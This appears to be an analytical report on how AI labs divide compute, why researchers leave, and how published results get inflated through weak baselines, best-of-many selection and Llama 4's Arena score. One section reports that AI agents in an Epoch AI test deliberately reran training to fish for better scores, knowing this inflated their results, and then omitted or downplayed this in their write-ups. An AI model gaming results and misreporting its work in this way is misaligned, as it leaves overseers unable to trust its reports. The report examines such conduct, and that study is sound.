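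Fisher and colleagues also found that when superiors did not use budgets to allocate resources, slack fell if people could see their co-workers' budgets and performance. This seems to conflict with Ruffle and Zhang's finding that people claimed more when they could see others' claims. The difference may be that Fisher's participants could compare their co-workers' budgets with the results, while participants in the dice game never learned what others had rolled. If so, a lab that publishes every team's compute request should also publish what each team achieved after its previous request.

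Some pay schemes try to make an accurate forecast the most profitable one. Suppose a manager receives $2 for each unit of output forecast and $1 for each unit produced beyond the forecast, and loses $3 for each unit of shortfall. A manager who expects to produce 10 units then has these choices:

| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $16 | +$2 | $18 |
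| 10 | $20 | None | $20 |
| 12 | $24 | −$6 | $18 |

Sprinkle and Williamson report that schemes designed to encourage honesty generally reduce slack, though people's attitudes to risk affect how well the schemes work.

The scheme stops working if a high forecast also wins compute that the team values more than the money lost by exaggerating. In the example, each unit of exaggeration costs the manager $1. If each unit also brings in chips worth $1.50 to the manager, a forecast of 12 is worth $18 + $3 = $21, compared with $20 for the honest forecast of 10. To prevent this, the lab would have to raise the penalty above $3.50 per unit of shortfall. It would also need a way to count units of output, which are hard to define for research into a new training method.

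### Managers with ties to the chief executive

In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) compared divisions' capital spending with their managers' ties to the chief executive. They collected the careers of 1,105 division managers at 224 large US companies between 2000 and 2008. They counted a tie when a manager and the chief executive had worked together elsewhere, had degrees from the same university or belonged to the same non-profit organisation, and measured how well connected each manager was relative to others at the same company.

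Division managers with more ties to the chief executive received more capital. An increase of one standard deviation in these ties was associated with 8.5 percent more capital, or about $5.3 million a year for a typical division. In a later version of the study (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012), managers with a tie received 9.2 percent more. Formal power, such as a board seat, seniority or a high salary, had no significant effect.

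Duchin and Sosyura tried to account for the possibility that connected managers might just be better managers. They controlled for each division's performance, the quality of its manager's university and other signs of ability. In their most convincing test, they looked at companies that changed their chief executive but kept the division manager. The division received more capital if the manager had stronger ties to the new chief executive than to the old one, and less if the ties were weaker. The manager's ability presumably stayed the same, so ability alone is a poor explanation.

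The explanation may be favouritism, or it may be that a chief executive can better judge what a familiar person says about a project. Duchin and Sosyura tried to separate the two by checking whether the money went to divisions in industries where investors expected growth. Ties to the chief executive were associated with worse investment and a lower company value at companies with weak governance, for example where managers and large institutions owned few of the shares. The opposite was true at companies that were hard to understand from outside.

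The measure of how hard a company is to understand is based on how many stock analysts follow it and how much their forecasts miss and disagree. It reflects what outsiders know, so it is only a rough guide to the gaps in the chief executive's knowledge of a division, which are what matter in the theory.

The pattern also varies across studies. Duchin and Sosyura describe research by Xuan that found chief executives used capital to win over managers they were not connected to. They also cite a study of one European conglomerate, where managers' influence affected how the company shared out unexpected cash but had little effect on planned investment. If the same is true of compute, connections may matter most when chips suddenly become available, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026, or when a team asks for flex compute. Nobody has published data to test this.

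Ties between managers may have a different effect from ties to the boss. Jandik and Salikhova (2025), in *Social Connections and Capital Allocation in Multidivisional Firms*, found that investment followed growth opportunities more closely in divisions whose managers were better connected to other division managers. The connections may not be the cause, but the association is a reason to be careful about splitting teams into rival groups, because people who talk to each other may be harder to mislead about each other's progress.

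### What executives say they go by

In February 2006, Graham, Harvey and Puri sent a survey to about 10,700 chief executives and 9,000 US finance chiefs for *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (2015). Those who replied included 1,017 chief executives and 549 finance chiefs at US companies. The table gives the share who called each factor important or very important when dividing capital among divisions.

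| Factor | US chief executives | US finance chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Project's net present value | 79% | 70% |
| Manager's reputation for delivering | 71% | 66% |
| Manager's confidence in the project | 69% | 62% |
| Division's past returns | 51% | 64% |
| Senior management's "gut feel" | 48% | 37% |
| Corporate politics | 10% | 23% |
| An even balance between divisions | 7% | 6% |

Net present value is the value today of the money a project is expected to bring in, minus its cost. It can be less objective than it looks, because the forecasts behind it often come from the people who want the project approved. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* found that top managers expect some opportunism from divisions and try to limit it with layers of approval, reporting requirements and pay schemes. Top managers also rely heavily on their opinion of a manager's abilities.

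The weight chief executives give to reputation supports the theory that repeated competition makes people more honest. Graham and colleagues interpret confidence as information about how certain a forecast is, which a sensible allocator would want. But the weight given to confidence is more worrying, because a manager who knows that most chief executives respond to it also has a reason to sound more certain than the evidence justifies.

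Chief executives were less than half as likely as finance chiefs to say that politics mattered. The two groups mostly worked at different companies, so they were mostly describing different decisions. Graham and colleagues point out that the person who makes the final decision may be the least willing to admit that politics affects it, and they treat the chief executives' figure as a minimum.

Very few executives said they aim for an even balance, although *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* found that companies tend towards one. Both could be true if companies arrive at even shares through compromise without intending to.

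Only 11 percent of the chief executives and 6 percent of the finance chiefs replied to the survey, and most of the companies were private and fairly small. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could compare them with what the companies did, which makes the survey better evidence of what executives believe than of how they behave.

### How far this carries over to AI labs

The experiments are good evidence that not everyone exaggerates as much as they can get away with, but much weaker evidence of how often AI researchers exaggerate. Participants in the dice game earned $16.25 on average, and a few extra dollars would matter little to them, whereas a large block of compute can make a researcher's career.

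In the die-roll experiments, a person who reports a 6 after rolling a 2 knows it is a lie. Researchers often don't know what their project is worth, so they can describe the best of five runs, or the most hopeful reading of a noisy result, and believe what they say. Conscience would do little to prevent that, so researchers at a lab could exaggerate more than people did in the experiments, even if they were just as honest. Punishing false statements helps against lying, but correcting sincere optimism requires someone else to repeat the experiment.

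The company studies involve real careers and large sums, so they are closer to an AI lab in that respect. Research directors probably rely on personal judgement even more than the executives in the survey do, because they can't calculate the net present value of an early experiment. OpenAI already seems to rely on reputation when it decides who controls its flexible pools of computing power.

Reputation takes time to build, however. The division managers that Duchin and Sosyura studied had been at their companies for an average of 12 years. A frontier lab judging a newcomer must rely on confidence, intuition or a former colleague's opinion, and these favour people who are already well connected.

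Such connections may help less at a lab where many leaders came from the same few places. Duchin and Sosyura compared each manager's ties with those of colleagues because a rare tie should matter more than a common one. If half the team leaders asking for chips once worked with the research director, that tie gives none of them much of an advantage.

A bigger difference is that project leaders at an AI lab can threaten to leave for a rival that has offered them a job, while players in the dice game could not threaten to move to another group. Executives may therefore give a project compute mainly to keep its leader, as the chief executive does in Scharfstein and Stein's model. An outsider could easily mistake this for favouritism, or think the leader had won the compute by exaggerating, even if the leader had described the project accurately.

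## What interviews and press reports say about research choices and departures

Most interviews and press reports about how compute quotas affected researchers concern Google, where several former researchers have spoken under their own names. A few cover OpenAI and newer labs. In these accounts, compute influenced what people worked on, whether they could finish it and sometimes whether they stayed. The accounts contain almost nothing about teams exaggerating their results, so they are better evidence about research choices than about how honestly teams report their work.

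### Working on the next Gemini

In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor competitors' models could tell. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he couldn't get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning. He told the story in Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026).

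Dai worked out from conversations that Google would not give him the chips, and took the idea elsewhere. Google does not seem to have turned down a formal request, so his project might not have appeared on a list of every request it refused, had Google kept one.

Dai said that researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions, because the answers might go into the next version of Gemini and leaders find such work easier to support. Tom McGrath left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. He said that people who join the main model get "the carrot of compute and promo[tion]" and a share in the glory of the big training run, and that "you won't have any accelerators if you don't". He said some researchers at top labs work on language models for these reasons even though they are really interested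 in other topics.

Lab leaders may see this as how allocation should work. Mark Chen wants OpenAI's staff to see the company's priorities in where the chips go, and a researcher who drops a pet project to improve the flagship model is following those priorities. Short-term work is also easier to judge honestly, since the lab finds out within months whether it helped. But ideas that need years, or that would help only in a different kind of model, are at a disadvantage. Dai's idea wasn't especially remote from Gemini, which already handled images. If he was right about his chances, an idea outside the current priorities had to be very strong to get support.

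Compute is scarce at Google partly because research has changed. Former employees told Bloomberg that researchers there always tried to get more compute, but that models used to be so small that a meaningful project needed little of it. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, Google put its money into large language models, and more recently into models that write code. A researcher with the same number of chips as in 2019 could now do much less work that anyone would notice.

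Working on the flagship model did not guarantee enough chips either. Ioannis Antonoglou had ample compute at DeepMind for AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, but later, on Gemini, he felt that Google was giving too little to post-training, which refines a model after its initial training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier and weren't sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI.

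Antonoglou was right about reinforcement learning, which is now one of OpenAI's main research areas. But reporters rarely seek out people who left over an idea that failed, so we can't infer from his case how often Google turns down good ideas.

The same problem affects the whole article. Dai, McGrath, Antonoglou and Anna Goldie, the other former researcher it quotes, all work at startups now, and at least three of them founded the company they work for. Founders who are raising money and hiring benefit from the story that a big lab couldn't do their work. Researchers who got the chips they wanted and stayed have less reason to talk to a reporter, and may need permission. Still, the four describe similar pressures, Bloomberg also drew on current employees, and McGrath's remark about carrots and sticks does little to promote his company. The incentive to work on Gemini is probably real, but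 it is unclear how many good projects it has displaced.

### Powerful sponsors

According to Advisor Perspectives' text of the Bloomberg interviews, access to compute also affects which leaders researchers align themselves with. The article gives no example of someone changing groups for this reason, but doing so would make sense at a lab where senior leaders allocate compute. It would also fit Duchin and Sosyura's finding that managers with ties to the chief executive get more capital.

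The best-documented sponsor at Google is Sergey Brin, a co-founder with no executive title. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) reported for Reuters that Brin has used his implicit power to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. Cai attributes this to a single anonymous source, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement. QbitAI's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese summary of foreign press reports, similarly reports that Brin sometimes steps in to move resources to projects he thinks are important.

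Brin's choices may be good, and a founder can act faster than a committee. But if he can redirect chips, a team has a reason to spend time getting his attention as well as making its official request, and people who see him often would find that easier. One engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that Brin is "incredibly hands-on" and a visible presence in the work on Gemini.

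### Losing chips to customers

Google's researchers compete for computing power with its customers as well as with each other. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg. He presumably meant the research lab, the search business and the cloud business. In the spring of 2026, the cloud business had more than $460 billion in signed contracts not yet counted as revenue, nearly double the amount a quarter earlier.

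The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* summarises a CNBC report that some Google researchers can't get the chips they need for ambitious projects, while Google Cloud rents the same chips to Anthropic, which builds competing models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has replied that securing compute for frontier models is the company's "first priority".

Both could be right. At Google, most compute for frontier models goes to Gemini, and a researcher with a different idea can't use a TPU that is training Gemini, just as they can't use one that Anthropic is renting.

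Observers disagree about whether Gemini or the cloud business is now winning the competition for Google's compute. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* argued after the August 2026 reshuffle that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won. 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters reporting, suggests that Google wants to concentrate its compute further to retake the lead in models. Cai reported only that senior cloud leaders expect less tension over TPUs now that Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab. Google publishes no figures that would settle the disagreement. None of these accounts predicts more chips for research unrelated to Gemini.

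### When a project stops for a quarter

Researchers can lose compute they already have. In 2024, Google paused some researchers' projects for about a quarter to make room for a large training run. Dai, who described the pause to Bloomberg, did not say how many projects stopped or what happened to the people who abandoned theirs. Google's statement to Bloomberg did not mention the pause. Some of the abandoned projects may have been weak ones that their researchers were willing to drop, and the large run may have been worth more than all of them together. But three months is a long time in this field, enough for another lab to publish the same idea or for teammates to move on to other work.

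The risk of a pause can also affect which projects researchers start. Suppose that in any quarter there is a one-in-ten chance that a lab pauses its small projects, and that researchers abandon half of the projects it pauses. An average of 5 percent of projects then end early each quarter. A one-quarter project has a 95 percent chance of reaching the end, while a two-year project has a chance of 0.95^8, or about 66 percent. The two-year project would have to be worth about 43 percent more to make up for the extra risk, before counting the longer wait. So an unreliable quota pushes people towards short projects even if their managers say they welcome long ones.

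Dai said that when a startup pays for a year of compute, "no one's going to take it away from you". But according to QbitAI, some cloud providers now ask startups for contracts lasting several years, with up to 30 percent of the price in advance, and some also want a guarantor. A startup can run out of money if it buys too much compute, and it has no parent company to borrow from if it buys too little.

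### OpenAI's side projects

In 2026, OpenAI cut back several projects outside its main business. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reports that the company closed the app for its video generator Sora, made cuts to its Atlas browser and hardware work, and merged a science team of about ten people into the team behind Codex, its coding product. According to the article, Fidji Simo, who then ran the product side, gave these projects lower priority to save money.

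Saving money and saving compute are hard to separate at an AI lab. 智东西 also relays a report by The Information that heavy spending on compute pushed OpenAI's 2025 gross margin below expectations. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, so closing the Sora app probably freed chips for other work. But designing a device takes few accelerators, so a shortage of chips can hardly explain that cut. Moving ten people into Codex also looks more like an attempt to focus attention than to free GPUs. The remaining priorities all involve revenue, especially from business customers and coding, where Anthropic had been growing very fast.

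Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left in April. In his farewell message, he wrote that it is easy to make the mistake of focusing only on what matters most, but that a research lab can thrive in the long run only by exploring many directions.

That is almost the reverse of David Luan's complaint about Google Brain. Peebles had a stake in the argument too, because OpenAI had just cut his project. His message is good evidence that OpenAI's priorities bothered a senior researcher, but weaker evidence that quotas drove him out, since a researcher with plenty of chips can still object to a company's strategy.

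Some current employees told The Information that power had moved from research to product teams after Simo arrived. If so, OpenAI's split of compute between research and products may have changed before anyone revised the ranking of research projects.

### Noam Shazeer's note

The most prominent departure that reporters have linked to compute is Noam Shazeer's. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back from Character.AI, his chatbot startup, and he became a co-lead of Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026.

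At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $2.7 billion would pay for about 154,000 H100s for a year. Google also got a technology licence and some of Shazeer's staff in the deal, so the money did not pay for him alone. Still, Google spent that much and then took compute away from one of his teams, which suggests that it could get money more easily than chips.

QbitAI treats the lack of compute as the reason Shazeer left. The order of events makes that plausible, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it made him its head of architecture research. Sam Altman said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's earliest days.

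虎嗅's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site, blames Google's bureaucracy for Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI. By its account, he had also left in 2021 after failing to get approval to release the chatbot Meena, and after he returned, new chat products still needed reviews by several departments, which could take months. Moyo (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* that Shazeer publicly called leaving "a difficult decision" and praised his colleagues. He did not mention compute in that message, but people rarely complain about budgets in farewell posts.

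The note is valuable evidence because Shazeer wrote it at the time, for his own team, whereas Dai and the other founders were looking back and had companies to promote. The note suggests that even a co-lead of Gemini could lose a dispute over chips. Shazeer also knew the problem from the allocator's side. It is unclear what the other project was and whether it deserved the chips more. If it did, Google allocated the compute correctly but may have lost a researcher as a result.

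Accounts of Demis Hassabis's move from running Google DeepMind to chairing it conflict in a similar way. QbitAI reports that he had long complained that his projects had too little compute, and that this contributed somewhat to his decision. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a Semafor report that Hassabis found management unfulfilling and had handed over daily operations about a year earlier. Both accounts could describe the same experience, since fighting over chips is a large part of managing an AI lab, but Semafor's would explain the move even if his projects had enough compute.

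### Other reasons to leave Google

Current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan mostly gave other reasons for the departures, including aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich by joining a lab before it went public. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that several people have also resigned over Google's April 2026 agreement to let the US military use its models.

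Compute could still be part of some of these reasons. A researcher who is frustrated at being behind may blame a shortage of chips, and one who wants to join the leading lab may expect more chips there. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists access to computing power among the things top researchers weigh, along with money, the lab's prospects and how responsibly its leaders will act.

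The Next Web goes much further and says that compute connects the success of Google's cloud business to the loss of its researchers. Its main example is Jeff Dean, who left with three senior colleagues to found a startup. But it quotes only two outsiders, a shareholder and a financial analyst, and the analyst explains the departures by saying that the researchers want to make history and have little interest in commercial work.

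Google disputes that it has a general problem with departures. It told Axios that a smaller proportion of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90 percent of people offered an AI role accept it.

These figures are a useful correction to stories about famous people leaving. They would be hard to explain if the chip shortage were driving out large numbers of ordinary researchers. However, an average can fall while a lab loses the few people who run its most important projects. Google also didn't define AI talent, and its figures for the first half of the year predate Dean's departure. The acceptance rate covers only people interested enough in a job at Google to go through its interviews.

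### Compute as an offer

Google offered Anna Goldie extra compute to stay, but she left to found Ricursive Intelligence. She told Bloomberg that the startup, which has raised $335 million, now has about as much compute as Google had offered.

She would not give the amount. If Ricursive spent all of its money renting H100s at $2 an hour each, it could run about 19,000 of them for a year. It also has to pay its staff, so the offer was probably well below that. Since she ended up with a similar quantity, the number of chips can't have been the main attraction of leaving, but she did gain control over how to use them.

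Her case also shows that a quota can depend on bargaining. Google found more chips for her once she was about to leave, although it was short of them, and another project would presumably have had to wait. An equally good researcher with no plans to leave would not have received the offer. If colleagues hear about such offers, more of them may look for other jobs, whether or not they want one.

People have also left startups for the big labs. In January 2026, three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI. A fourth had already gone to Meta. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggested that access to computing power may have been a significant factor. Large labs buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, and a new lab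 may struggle to get enough even with $2 billion.

A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines staff, the best-informed source in the article, disagreed, saying the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the startup's unclear product plans, though these had become clearer by then. At OpenAI, the three joined Simo's side of the company, which makes products, instead of Chen's research organisation, which would be an odd choice if they mainly wanted chips for research.

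Meta reportedly offered researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more. Kahn and Goldman describe these offers purely as pay. New hires at Google and Meta could also sell their shares within months, which employees of a young startup can't do. Because the money was so large, it would take very good evidence to show that any researcher moved to get more computing power.

Compute can explain moves in either direction, which is part of its appeal as an explanation. Dai and Goldie left a giant company for startups and said they had better access to compute there. Kahn and Goldman suggest that others may have left a startup for a giant because they wanted more. Both could be true, because a startup with few or no customers can promise a researcher a small, uninterrupted supply, while a large lab has far more chips but may reassign them. Someone with a modest idea of their own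 might then prefer the startup, and someone who wants to train the biggest models would go to the large lab. But the theory fits almost any departure unless a reporter knows what each person wanted to build and how many chips it needed.

### Did concentrating compute pay off?

The people who left are describing the drawbacks of a policy that Google adopted to catch up with OpenAI, and Google succeeded for a time. Gemini 3 outperformed its competitors in November 2025, and OpenAI responded by declaring a "code red", an internal emergency, according to Nolan.

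The best case for Google concentrating its computing power is that a single large effort produced a leading model within about three years of ChatGPT, which the company's earlier, divided efforts had not managed. But in those years Google also rehired Shazeer, got Brin involved again and spent far more on data centres, so nobody can say how much of the success came from moving chips away from smaller projects.

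The lead was also brief. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next large model, had missed three release dates. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while competitors were pulling ahead in coding and agents. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both areas but disputed that low morale had held its models back.

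If the engineers are right, Google concentrated its effort well enough, but on the wrong thing. Such a mistake does more harm under central control, because few people have the chips to work on anything else. A lab with more independent teams might already have had a strong coding project to expand. But it might also have had 20 small teams doing 20 other things, which is how Luan remembers Google Brain.

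Central control also makes it easier to change course. One engineer told Nolan that when something is badly underperforming, Google usually responds with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Coding is now a major focus at the lab. SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's odds of regaining the lead had "dropped to zero", which looks too confident now that Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models.

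Another engineer said that months passed before the lab realised what it had missed, and that the effort to catch up then became "political". Each time a lab changes course, a researcher whose project depends on its priorities can gain or lose chips, regardless of the project's latest results.

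## Whether AI researchers overstate progress, and whether compute is the reason

AI researchers may report more progress than they have made, and competition for chips may be one reason. Several studies show that published results are often inflated, but almost no public evidence connects inflated results to requests for compute.

### Speed-ups that shrink on retesting

The best measurements concern optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) during training. Labs have long relied on one called AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, usually claiming that they train a model much faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten such claims: eight of a 2× speed-up, one of 3× and one of 1.4×. Labs could save a lot of money if these claims were right, yet hardly any had switched.

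Wen and colleagues suspected that the inventors had compared their optimizers with a weak version of AdamW. Several papers had used AdamW with the learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. The learning rate is a setting that controls how far the parameters move at each step. When Wen and colleagues changed only that setting, on a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast.

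This is enough to create a false gain. Suppose AdamW needs 10 billion tokens of training data with the copied setting and 5 billion with a good one. A new optimizer, which its inventors have tuned carefully, also needs 5 billion. They will report a 2× speed-up, although the new optimizer is no better than AdamW with a good setting.

The retest covered 11 optimizers, including AdamW. For each one, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly improved the model's predictions, and went on until nothing helped. They did this in full only for the smaller models and mostly predicted the best settings for the largest. Then they estimated how much data AdamW would need to match each rival:

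speed-up = data AdamW needs / data the rival needs

| Parameters in the model | Best speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4× |
| 300 to 520 million | About 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1× |
| 7 billion (projection for one optimizer, Muon) | None; slightly worse than AdamW |

No optimizer came close to 2×. The inventors of Soap, who had tuned AdamW separately for their comparison, had claimed 1.4×, which was the closest claim to the retest's result.

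The way speed-ups shrink with size matters most when a lab divides compute, because a team usually has only a small experiment's result when it asks for a large run. On a run that costs $400 million, roughly Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-4.5, a 1.4× speed-up would save about $114 million and a 1.1× speed-up about $36 million. A team that accurately reported 1.4× from a small experiment could therefore lead the lab to expect about three times the savings it would get. Even the $36 million may be too high, because the fastest optimizers can need up to 10 percent more computation per step, which would cancel nearly all of a 1.1× gain.

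The 7-billion figure is much less certain than the others because it comes from a curve fitted to 16 runs, all on models with at most 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, trusted a variant of Muon enough to train its very large Kimi K2 model with it. Another careful comparison, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimizers differently, apparently because it used much smaller batches.

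Some of the errors look innocent. The inventors of the Sophia optimizer did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software failed to shuffle the training data fully, which made the best rate look much lower than it was. In the retest, Sophia offered no significant speed-up on models below 500 million parameters. Results from unfinished runs can also mislead, because an optimizer that leads halfway through may fall behind by the end. A team that has to present its progress before a budget review may have only such results to show.

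### The best of many tries

Researchers can also inflate a result by testing many versions and reporting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies doing this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and it let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google. They also found 16 from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

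The gain comes partly from luck. If N versions are equally good and each score contains some random error, the expected highest score rises with N:

| Versions tested | Expected error in the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

Singh and colleagues checked the effect by secretly submitting the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two scores. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are 95 percent ranges and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

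Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the best one also finds a better model. For example, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Companies normally have several candidates at the end of development and must choose among them. The winning score can mislead readers who don't know how many other candidates there were.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclose this. Their simulations are also hard to rely on, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The double submission is simpler and more convincing evidence than the simulations.

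The same thing can happen inside a lab even if no one publishes a score. If a team tests ten equally good variants and shows its research director only the best result, that result will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. The director could correct for this by asking how many variants the team tested.

### Llama 4

The best-known misleading result from a large AI company came from one of Meta's private models. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for what it called an "experimental chat version", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

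The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The version Meta had released was then ranked far lower, in 32nd place according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

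Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied that the company had trained models on the test questions. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the Arena's rules did not forbid customized models and that Meta had put the word "experimental" in the name. The score was real, but readers could easily attribute it to the wrong model.

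Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he left the company that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

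LeCun knew the company well, but he had said that he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. He also considers such models a dead end and was founding a startup based on a different approach. Still, outsiders had already found the mismatch, so the evidence for it does not depend on him. His account of Zuckerberg's reaction is harder to check.

If that account is right, the misleading score had serious consequences for the team. But anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the Arena's version, so people noticed the difference within days. Nobody outside a lab can check an internal experiment that way, and a research director may never rerun it.

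Companies seem to report scores more accurately on tests that others can easily rerun. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results for one model from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. Even Llama 4 Maverick's published score of 69.8 percent was within the margin of error of Epoch AI's 67 percent.

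The check could have missed small exaggerations, since the margin of error for each model was several points. Companies had reported seven of the eight scores themselves, and the other came from a third party. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's scores, and the seven averaged about one point higher. That could easily be chance. The check does rule out inflation on anything like the scale of the optimizer claims, at least for this one test.

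### Could an allocator tell?

Inflated claims would do little harm if the people who allocate compute could spot weak projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how well experts judge research before it is done. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

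Before the discussion, the estimated agreement among researchers was 53 percent, little better than guessing. Afterwards, counting only judgements people were highly confident in, it rose to 68 percent. This was agreement with a different pair of researchers, so the rise was not only due to two people persuading each other. One cause of the original disagreements was that people had misread the proposals.

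For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Even on these fairly clear cases, human researchers would match the reference choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best AI model in the study, matched it 60 percent of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

In the earlier example of two teams whose projects are each worth 10 or 4, suppose the allocator ignores the teams' claims and picks the better project with probability p whenever the two differ. The average yield is then

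5.5 + 3p.

With p at 0.77, the lab gets 7.8, a little over half the possible improvement on a coin toss. With p at 0.53, it gets 7.1, which is barely better than a coin toss.

This treats agreement with the reference choices as accuracy, but those choices are experts' preferences, and no one carried out the proposals to see which were better. A research director would also have advantages these reviewers lacked, such as early results and the chance to question the team. On the other hand, a team asking for compute will have thought hard about what the director wants to hear, whereas the AI model that wrote these proposals had no compute to gain.

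### When agents write the report

AI agents may increasingly write the first drafts of progress reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique recently invented by humans, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes and which neither agent's model had seen.

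Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after correcting for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, the same problem as in Arena. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

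The write-ups left most of this out. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both described their methods in detail as though they were new, and barely acknowledged the older work those methods built on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a manager who checked each sentence for false statements would probably have approved them.

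It is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. But the agents had their whole compute budget from the start and could not get more by writing a better report, so competition for chips did not cause the inflation.

Agents can also correct themselves. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared and reviewed one another's studies. The first laboratory had 62 agents, and 20 of them openly corrected something they had claimed before their studies came out. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

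A lab could ask for something similar. The cluster's scheduler logs every job, including reruns that would not appear in a ledger of reported numbers. If a report describes one successful run and the log contains 30 similar ones, the allocator can ask about the others.

### No direct evidence about compute

No public document or testimony seems to show a researcher inflating an internal result to get compute. Economic theory predicts that teams will do this. Noam Shazeer has described hundreds of groups all saying that their work is going well, which is consistent with that prediction, but he did not say that any of them were wrong. Ai2's researchers did inflate their priority labels to get GPUs, but a researcher can exaggerate how urgent a job is and still report its results honestly.

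The lack of public accounts is only weak evidence that researchers don't exaggerate their progress to get compute. Compute requests and internal results are confidential, and people who exaggerated have little reason to say so. The researchers who talk to reporters have usually been refused compute, and that is what they complain about.

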